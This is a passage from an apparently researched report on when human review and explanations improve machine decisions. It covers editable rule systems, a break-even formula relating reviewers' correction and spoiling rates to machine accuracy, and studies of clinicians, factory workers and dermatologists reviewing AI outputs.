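The explanation can be unreliable too. Instead of using the copies, many methods penalise the model during training for relying on inputs that people have marked as irrelevant. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that these methods measure reliance using explanations that can change when the input changes slightly, so a model could avoid the penalty while still relying on the marked inputs. The paper proposes making the explanations more robust, which would improve the measurement but would not correct for people marking the wrong inputs.

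A system can also ask people for their own reasons. Dix and colleagues describe one that responds when a person's answer seems to contradict an earlier one. Suppose the reviewer approves an applicant, and the system shows her a nearly identical applicant she refused last week. She could admit a mistake, or explain that this applicant has a rent record and the earlier one did not. They suggest that the system should learn from her explanation as well as her decision. They also suggest letting experts state how much each fact influenced them, such as 0.8 for a high white blood cell count and 0.4 for a fever.

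Most of these proposals would require changes to how models learn, and none can make up for missing data. Dix and colleagues distinguish a doctor who recognises an irregular heart rhythm in data the system already has from one who notices during an examination that a patient looks grey. A model might learn to detect the rhythm, but it can't use the patient's colour unless someone records it.

### Rules that people can rewrite

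Correcting one case at a time is slow if the reviewer's objection is to a general rule. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, built a system called CoExplain that lets people rewrite the rules themselves. It presents a neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, which people can use in three ways:

- **Read:** The system trains a tree to imitate the network's answers, and the person inspects it.
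- **Write:** The person changes the tests, their thresholds or their order, and the system converts her tree into an equivalent network.
- **Enhance:** The system retrains that network on data and shows a revised tree next to hers. She can accept all of it, some of it or none.

The conversion works because arithmetic can imitate logic. Suppose the reviewer writes "refuse if the applicant has at least two missed payments and no rent record". Let p be 1 if the first condition is true and 0 if it is false, and let q do the same for the second. The network can then calculate:

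p and q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The result is 1 only if both conditions are true. The threshold of two missed payments becomes an ordinary number in the network, so retraining can adjust it. When the system enhances her rules, it tries to minimise a total penalty:

penalty = errors on the data + b × difference from her predictions + t × difference from her tree

The person sets b and t with two sliders. The higher she sets them, the closer the new tree stays to hers and the less the data influences it. She can also lock a threshold to stop the system from changing it.

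Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university, who worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers deliberately created a disagreement by training the AI on one part of the data and giving participants guideline rules drawn from another. One group could only read the AI's rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third used CoExplain.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
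|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the kind of data that trained the AI | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the kind of data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the final rules into the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The overall effect on accuracy in the second row was not statistically significant, despite the large differences. Taken at face value, the table shows that edits helped with one kind of case and hurt with the other. Reviewers' rules might help a bank that starts lending to young renters after years of lending mainly to homeowners, but they might lower accuracy by up to 19 percentage points at a bank whose customers stay the same. CoExplain roughly halved that loss and also saved time.

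The researchers supplied the knowledge that participants put into the model, so the study shows that people can transfer a rule they have been given. It provides less evidence on whether people's own rules would be any good. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues found that most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

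Editing the rules also helped people predict the AI's answers. With the rules in view, participants who could edit them predicted correctly in 93% to 94% of the heart disease cases, compared with 74% for those who could only read them. This is partly because the first group had helped write the rules. Being able to predict a system's answers is still useful, since it should make it easier for a reviewer to notice when something has gone wrong.

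Rules can also take less work than examples. With CoExplain, users spent under four minutes editing a heart disease model to bring it closer to the guidelines. Chen and colleagues estimated that bringing a model equally close by labelling examples would take about 16 minutes and 148 cases. But their estimate used simulated labels that came from the guideline rules themselves. Labelling examples may be the only practical option for knowledge that is hard to put into a few tests, such as what a suspicious scan looks like.

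### Experts who correct training data

A person who can't write a good rule may still recognise bad data. *EXMOS* (2024) describes a system that lets healthcare experts choose what data a diabetes model learns from. An expert can remove diastolic blood pressure if they think it is unimportant, or filter out patients over 80 if they think those patients don't belong in the data. *Towards Directive Explanations* (Bhattacharya, 2024) reports that, in studies of this system with 100 experts, explanations of the model alone were a poor guide to changing the data, and combining them with explanations of the data worked best.

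*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared such manual changes with automatic ones. Half of the 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers selected variables and set limits themselves. The other half could only choose from corrections the system proposed, such as for outliers or an imbalance between sick and healthy patients. Each participant had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly.

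In the manual group, 84% of participants ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% in the automatic group. Manual changes took many more clicks but no more retraining attempts. But about 29% of the manual attempts failed to improve accuracy, and some made the model worse. Most participants were in their twenties and some were still in training, so more experienced clinicians might do better.

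People who keep retraining a model until its accuracy rises may find settings that suit the test data but do not work elsewhere, a risk that Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge. Overall accuracy can also hide which patients the errors affect. A model trained without patients over 80 might do better for everyone else and worse for them, and the average would barely show that decline if few of the test patients were that old.

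### Why people like to adjust a forecast

People are more willing to use a system that accepts their input, whether or not the input is any good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

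In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second experiment, with 816 participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
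| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting participants make a tiny change had almost the same effect as letting them make one five times as large. Participants had the same facts about each student as the model, so they had no extra information to contribute. Their forecasts improved because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were.

This result is good for a forecaster who would otherwise ignore a useful model, but its value for oversight is doubtful. If the bank let its reviewer adjust any score by up to 2 points, she might use the scorecard more willingly. But she could not raise this applicant's 46 above 48, so her input would not change the decision. An organisation could allow small adjustments to win people's cooperation while leaving them almost no power over the outcome.

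Asking people for information before the system answers can also make them more likely to accept its answer. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023), people identified uncommon birds with the help of an AI system. Those who helped to generate its suggestions by describing the bird's features were more willing to agree with them and viewed the system more positively. Agreeing was often sensible, because participants lacked the knowledge to identify the birds alone, but contributing to an answer does not make someone better able to check it.

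More freedom to adjust does not always improve results either. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment with 292 people in which the option to monitor and adjust recommendations increased the preference for an algorithm over an equally accurate person by 7 percentage points. The option also made the final decisions less accurate, because participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. The child-welfare workers were better at correcting bad recommendations, at least when scores were too low, and they could draw on a call and a set of records.

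### Wrong, dishonest and wasted input

A mistaken override affects one applicant, but a mistaken correction that retrains the model can affect all of them. If a reviewer who believes that renters are unreliable writes that belief into the scorecard as a rule, it will count against every renter who applies, not just the few she could harm through her own decisions. Chen and colleagues note that retraining on data can correct some bad rules, but this won't help if the data contain the same prejudice. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that other experts approve changes and that the system keep earlier versions so that people can undo a change.

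Dishonest input has received less attention. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention deliberate manipulation as a risk but did not test it, and participants in such studies seldom have anything to gain by lying, whereas loan applicants do. If the bank accepted claims about rent without proof, everyone scoring from 45 to 49 could get a loan by claiming a perfect record, and the 5 points would soon stop distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. The bank could ask for statements showing the payments, but this would exclude honest tenants who pay in cash.

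People can also give feedback that changes nothing, and they may have no way of knowing. In their second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues told participants to wait five seconds while the classifier updated itself with everyone's feedback. Participants then corrected another 40 pictures, although the classifier did not exist. A real system could also waste all of people's feedback if nobody connected the feedback form to the training data, or if the model could not learn from the corrections.

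A bank can easily show a reviewer how a single fact affects a score. She enters the rent record and sees the score change from 46 to 51. After retraining the model, the bank could run last month's applications through the old and new versions and show her which decisions differ. If none do, she can stop marking paper forms as irrelevant and ask the people who maintain the model why her corrections have had no effect.

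## When does human review make machine decisions more reliable?

Human review makes machine decisions more reliable only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce by changing right answers. When the machine is usually right, they have many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

### The break-even condition

The result depends on three numbers. The machine's accuracy, a, is the share of its outputs that are right. The correction rate, c, is the share of its wrong outputs that end as right decisions after review. The spoiling rate, s, is the share of its right outputs that end as wrong decisions. The right decisions after review are the right outputs that survive it plus the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects:

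reviewed accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a leaves the change that review makes, which is (1 − a)c − as. This is positive if:

c / s > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. A machine with 90% accuracy is correct nine times for each mistake, so the reviewer's correction rate has to be more than nine times her spoiling rate. The following cases are invented, with counts per 1,000 decisions.

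| a | c | s | Mistakes corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Reviewed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 | 45 | 0.895 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 40 | 18 | 0.922 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 4 | 20 | 0.974 |

The reviewer in the first row catches 40% of the machine's mistakes but changes one in twenty of its right answers to a wrong one, so the decisions would be slightly better without her. In the second row she spoils fewer right answers, and review helps. The third row pairs the second row's reviewer with a better machine, and she more than doubles the number of errors, from 10 to about 26. At her rates in the last two rows, review reduces errors when the machine's accuracy is below about 95% and adds errors when it is higher.

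An organisation that replaces its model with a better one therefore can't assume that review still helps, or that the reviewer's rates will stay the same. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower c, and a reviewer who seldom sees a mistake may intervene less, which would lower both rates.

If a decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Review therefore makes such decisions more reliable only if more than half of the overrides are right. The shares of correct overrides in the table are 47%, 69% and 17%.

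Suppose a reviewer ignores the machine and is right in a share h of cases, whether or not the machine is right. Then c = h and s = 1 − h in the formula, so the reviewed accuracy is h, and she improves on the machine only if she is more accurate than it is. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only if she leaves most outputs alone and overrides mainly where the machine is wrong.

### Radiologists with a fallible assistant

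Few studies report both rates, but they can be estimated from a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists categorised mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so *a* was 0.70 and the break-even ratio was 2.3. The rates below are calculated from how often the radiologists chose the correct category after correct and incorrect suggestions.

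| Readers | c | s | c / s | Estimated accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 71% |

Only the very experienced readers corrected more errors than they introduced, and they improved on the accuracy of the suggestions alone by about one percentage point. If they had corrected wrong suggestions and overruled right ones at the same rates with a 95% accurate system, they would have lowered its accuracy to about 80%. However, some of the changes counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements about neighbouring categories, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong in 30% of cases.

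### When some mistakes cost more than others

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a hospital might prefer twenty false alarms to one missed haemorrhage. Let K(s) be the cost of a decision that the reviewer spoils and K(c) the cost of a mistake that she corrects. Review then reduces the total cost of errors if:

c / s > [a / (1 − a)] × [K(s) / K(c)]

Suppose a system clears 1,000 head scans as showing no bleeding and is wrong about 10 of them. A reviewer with the rates in the last row of the first table finds 4 of the missed haemorrhages and raises about 20 false alarms. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.4%, but the review is worth having if a missed haemorrhage is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

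Costs can also make the test harder to pass. In the invented loan case, the reviewer sees only refusals, so each override grants a loan. If a default costs the bank five times what it earns from a good loan, and 90% of the refusals are right, her correction rate must be more than 45 times her spoiling rate. An applicant would weigh the errors differently, since he bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal. The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count, and a bank that counts only its own will find review less worthwhile than its customers do.

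The break-even condition compares human review with letting the machine decide alone. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes this comparison as one of two possible standards of success. The other is that a person with the machine should do no worse than a person without it. This second standard is the relevant one where the law or the risk rules out letting the machine decide alone, and it is often much easier to meet.

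### What experiments on human-machine teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

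The results behind the average depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this well because the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
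| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The break-even ratio was 2.7 in both tasks, so the results differ only because people corrected the AI's mistakes and spoiled its right answers at different rates. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never spoiled a right answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

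These experiments mostly predate today's language models, and the losses may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall gain or loss. But a newer synthesis gives no sign that the losses have disappeared. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and screen experiments with generative AI and extract their data. The agents repeat the process as new papers appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

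The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The agents may also have made errors, although a second agent built on a different company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found none wrong. The comparison is also a little unfair to teams, because picking the better of two noisy averages in each experiment sets the baseline slightly above either partner's true performance.

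Neither synthesis measures c or s, and both include tasks such as writing, which have little to do with reviewing decisions. They still support the break-even condition's implication that adding a human reviewer to a machine that is more accurate than she is will usually reduce accuracy, unless her overrides are unusually selective.

### Does conversation change the result?

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people working with GPT-4o answered questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. In the study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with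 Llama raised it by 16.

People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they did more than copy its answers. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older experiments in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better of the two answers.

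The contrast suggests that conversation can help people find mistakes that a one-way recommendation leads them to accept. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks, people and systems, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the gain may also come from the model getting several attempts at a question during a conversation. Newer models would probably answer most of these questions correctly on the first attempt, leaving people fewer mistakes to find.

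Riedl and Weidmann also estimated each person's ability to work with AI separately from their ability to work alone. The two were related, but solo ability did not predict at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI. People who were better at inferring what information the model had collaborated with it more effectively, but were no better at solving problems alone. A hospital that appoints its best diagnosticians as reviewers may therefore miss some of the people who would be best at reviewing.

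### Machines with a large lead

In some tasks, machines now outperform people by so much that few people could pass the break-even point by skill alone. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps, as a doctor would. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that it uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask about a patient's history, which tests to order and when to revise its hypotheses. The test used 304 very difficult published cases and a separate set of more typical emergency cases. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, a program called the Gatekeeper supplies test results on request and can make up plausible ones for tests that the original case did not report.

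The scores below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency | 80% | 47% |

The system and the physicians worked separately, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a physician reviewed the system's diagnoses. To improve on the system, she would have to overrule it selectively. At 83% accuracy the break-even ratio is 4.9, so a physician who corrected a fifth of the system's mistakes could change no more than about 4% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. If she relied on her own diagnosis every time, accuracy would fall to 36%.

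The physicians were generalists working alone, and a specialist or a team might do considerably better. The cases were simulated, and the very difficult ones were of a kind that most doctors seldom see. Microsoft plans a hospital study that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, but this would not test human review either.

Doctors may gain little from using a model that diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group using conventional resources. The physicians with the model could have achieved most of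 that improvement by adopting its answers, so they evidently ignored or overrode much of what it got right.

### Advice first or own judgement first

People often follow wrong advice and reject right advice, so designers have tried changing when they receive it. In one approach, called cognitive forcing, the reviewer records her own judgement before seeing the machine's, so she has to think about the case before she can rely on the recommendation. If people anchor on a recommendation and adjust too little from it, this should raise c.

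In the trial of diagnostic workflows by Everett and colleagues, it made little difference whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Seventy clinicians worked with a custom version of GPT that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on disagreements. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. The differences between the two orders, and between each order and the AI alone, were not statistically significant. The commentary on disagreements, which both groups saw, may have mattered more than the order.

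Schlicker and colleagues also tested the order of advice, but with an AI that became much less accurate during the experiment. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before hearing each recording. The others classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

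Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Review already failed the break-even standard in the first block, where the AI alone was right 90% of the time. Whatever their correction rate was, participants must have changed at least 9% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so participants' accuracy equals their correction rate. Guessing would have scored about 50%, and someone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by contradicting it.

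Judging before seeing the advice did not help overall, and in the last block it seemed to hurt. Participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Yet the first group's unaided classifications had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so these participants must have given up right answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a loss of confidence. As the AI got worse and disagreed with participants more often, their confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI. A person who has heard that a system is 96% accurate may reasonably take a disagreement as a sign that she is wrong. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

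The result for the last block is less certain than the overall decline. The difference of 12.5 percentage points between the groups has a standard error of about 7, so the true difference could easily be much smaller. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and this may have affected the two groups differently. A real system would probably fail less suddenly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first is harmful in general, but it shows that a hospital cannot rely on judging first to catch a malfunction.

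Judging first also leaves a record of whether the reviewer deferred to the machine. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case.

### Where to put friction

Cognitive forcing is one kind of deliberate friction, a step that slows the reviewer down so that she thinks before acting. Other kinds include a compulsory delay, a written reason and a second signature. Their effect should depend on which action they slow down. If the bank requires a written reason whenever its reviewer overrides the scorecard, she will probably override less, which lowers both c and s. If it requires one whenever she accepts a refusal, she will probably override more, which raises both.

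The reviewer in the earlier example lowered a machine's accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, with c = 0.40 and s = 0.05. If requiring a second signature on overrides stopped half of her bad ones and a quarter of her good ones, c would fall to 0.30 and s to 0.025. The reviewed accuracy would rise to 90.75%, even though she would correct fewer mistakes. If the requirement instead stopped the same proportion of good and bad overrides, the ratio of c to s would stay at 8, and review would still lower accuracy, though by less.

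Making a machine's decisions harder to override can also leave its mistakes uncorrected. This may have happened at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. The rule may still have made sense if missing an endangered child is much worse than an unnecessary investigation. Designers should decide which error is worse before choosing whether to add steps to accepting or overriding a machine's recommendation.

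### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A reviewer does less damage if she never sees the cases that the machine almost certainly got right. The break-even condition gives a rule for choosing the others. Let m be the probability that the machine is right about a particular case. Putting m in place of a and rearranging gives:

send the case to the reviewer if m < c / (c + s)

For the reviewer with c = 0.40 and s = 0.05, the threshold is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. Suppose the machine is 97% likely to be right in 800 of its 1,000 cases and 62% likely to be right in the other 200. Its overall accuracy is still 90%.

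| Cases | Machine right | Corrected by review | Spoiled by review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 776 | 10 | 39 | 747 |
| 200 uncertain | 124 | 30 | 6 | 148 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |

If she reviews only the uncertain cases, 776 + 148 = 924 decisions are right. With the same rates, she now raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points instead of lowering it by half a point, and she does a fifth of the work.

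This rule assumes that the reviewer sees the machine's answer. If she decides the case without it, the system should defer to her when she is more likely than the machine to be right about that case. Under either rule, an organisation can also account for the cost of her time by sending her a case only when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than that cost.

The example assumes the reviewer has the same rates in both groups, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people. If she spoiled 20% of the right answers in the uncertain cases, the threshold would fall to 67% and reviewing those cases would gain only about 6 right decisions. An organisation therefore needs to measure c and s on the kind of case it plans to send for review.

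The rule also depends on calibration, and it misses errors that the machine makes with high confidence, such as a refusal based on a stranger's missed payments. A malfunction could be worse. If the heart-sound system had reported high confidence while giving only wrong answers, the rule would have sent no cases for human review. The organisation should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect such failures, because they can track a system's results across many patients.

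Another option is to divide each case into parts. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, recommend giving each subtask to whichever partner does it better. The bank's reviewer could check whether the missed payments are the applicant's, and the scorecard could then calculate the result. She would inform the decision without needing to second-guess the score.

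The evidence for dividing work between people and AI is promising but limited. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI performed better, relative to the stronger partner alone, when they divided the work. They call this finding exploratory because the experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

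### When review adds accuracy

A reviewer is most likely to help if she has information that the machine lacks, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. Greater skill at the same task also helps, as it did in the bird example, but that advantage is less likely to last because the next model may be better. A reviewer who sees only what the machine has already processed, and is worse at interpreting it, can add little except on the cases the machine handles worst.

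The cases the reviewer sees must also contain enough mistakes that she corrects more decisions than she spoils. For the bank, those are cases with scores close to the cut-off, in a range that narrows as the scorecard improves. Explanations, workload and incentives may all change how many mistakes she catches and how many correct decisions she spoils, so rates measured in a quiet experiment may not hold in a busy office.

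The bank cannot measure c and s directly, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But when the reviewer overrides a refusal, the bank makes the loan and eventually learns whether the borrower repays. If a default costs five times what a good loan earns, her overrides make the bank money only if more than five in six of those borrowers repay. The bank can calculate that share from its own books if it records which loans came from overrides.

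## When do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation is supposed to help a reviewer tell a machine's wrong outputs from its right ones. It should therefore raise the correction rate, c, without raising the spoiling rate, s. Sceptics think explanations mainly persuade people to agree with the machine, which would lower both rates.

We can't tell from overall accuracy which account is right. The reviewer with c = 0.40 and s = 0.05 turns a machine's 90% accuracy into 89.5%. If the machine's explanations convinced her to accept everything, both rates would fall to zero and accuracy would rise to 90%. The explanations would seem to have helped, even though she no longer caught any errors. A useful study therefore reports separately what people did when the machine was right and when it was wrong.

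### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In one of its examples, a system says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. A person can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less work than searching for a route, and she only has to solve the mazes where the drawn path fails. Without the drawing, she would have to solve each maze herself or take the answer on trust.

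Even for mazes, an explanation lets a reviewer verify only some answers. If the path it gives crosses a wall, another path may still exist, and no single path can show that a maze has no way through.

When an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which shows how much his age and earlier convictions contributed to the prediction. A judge can consider whether these weights look sensible, but she can't determine from them whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld suspect that people feel reassured when the weights match their intuitions and often explain away the difference when they don't.

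An explanation therefore has to be cheaper to check than the task is to redo, and checking it has to expose the error. A little arithmetic shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose the bank's reviewer has an hour for 30 files, 3 of which contain a mistake. Reassessing a file from scratch takes 20 minutes and always reveals the mistake. Checking an explanation takes 2 minutes and reveals the mistake in a share e of the wrong files. In an hour, she can reassess 3 files picked at random and find 0.3 mistakes on average, or check all 30 explanations and find 3e. Checking explanations finds more mistakes if:

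e > cost of checking / cost of redoing

If an explanation takes 2 minutes to check and reassessing a file takes 20, the explanation is worth reading only if it exposes more than 10% of the mistakes (2/20). An explanation that exposes half of them would let the reviewer find five times as many in the same time as she could by reassessing files. If it took 15 minutes to check, it would have to expose more than 75%.

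An explanation can meet this condition for one mistake but not for another. In the invented loan case, a feature attribution points the reviewer to the missed payments, which she can check with the lender that reported them. But she can't judge from it whether 7 points is too much to deduct for a short credit history.

Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the model hardly matters for catching errors. A reviewer could check a path through a maze just as easily if a different program had drawn it. Faithfulness still matters to someone who wants to repair the model or challenge the grounds for its decisions. But by their argument, the many studies that tried to improve reviewers' decisions by making explanations more faithful were largely misdirected.

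To support their argument, they classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and machine together outperformed either alone.

| Explanation | Results | Team outperformed both |
|---|---|---|
| Did not allow verification | 24 | 3, but teams without the explanation also did so |
| Allowed verification | 5 | 5 |

The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, apparently after seeing the results, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to see it as checkable. Outperforming both partners is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could raise c considerably and the team might still do worse than a very accurate machine. The account needs tests in which someone decides which explanations are checkable before the outcome is known.

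### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They tested heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that uses colour to mark the areas of an image that contributed most to the model's output. Unlike most researchers in this field, they gave people with relevant training a task close to their normal work.

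In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects such as a missing component. Everyone saw a reference image of a faultless product and a quality score from the AI. The only difference between the groups was that some workers also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the other experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

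| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correction rate | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Spoiling rate | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correction rate | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Spoiling rate | 27.6% | 17.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both experiments, people who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, while people who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the AI alone. The factory workers spent about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps.

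In the factory study, workers who saw explanations corrected more of the AI's mistakes and overrode fewer of its correct outputs, as advocates of explanation hope. A plausible reason is that the explanations made the outputs easier to check. A worker can look at the marked spot, compare it with the reference image and see whether a component is missing. Senoner and colleagues mention that dust and changes in lighting can cause wrong predictions, and a worker could quickly recognise such a mistake if the heatmap were centred on a speck of dust.

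The radiologists improved in a different way. They overruled the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern persuasion would produce. Their ratio of c to s still rose from 2.1 to 2.8, because s fell proportionally more than c, so the heatmap made their review more worthwhile by the break-even condition. But it didn't help them find more disease, since both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The gain came from fewer false alarms. A marked area on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but most of the task is deciding whether the shadow there is a lesion.

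*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also found that explanations helped specialists. An AI system with explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with a standard AI system. The dermatologists' eyes also fixed on more points when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which suggests that they worked harder on those cases. That would be a good sign if the extra effort went into checking, but we can't tell from the rise in balanced accuracy whether it did.

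### Who can check a written reason?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written rationales from a language model with heatmaps and with similar images from past cases. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

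| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the gain and the loss, and written rationales increased them most, which looks like persuasion. Written rationales also had the best overall result because the AI was usually right, though the overall differences between explanations were not statistically significant. If the same changes held for other systems, a written rationale would give better overall results than a prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. It might still do more harm than good if the additional errors included missed melanomas.

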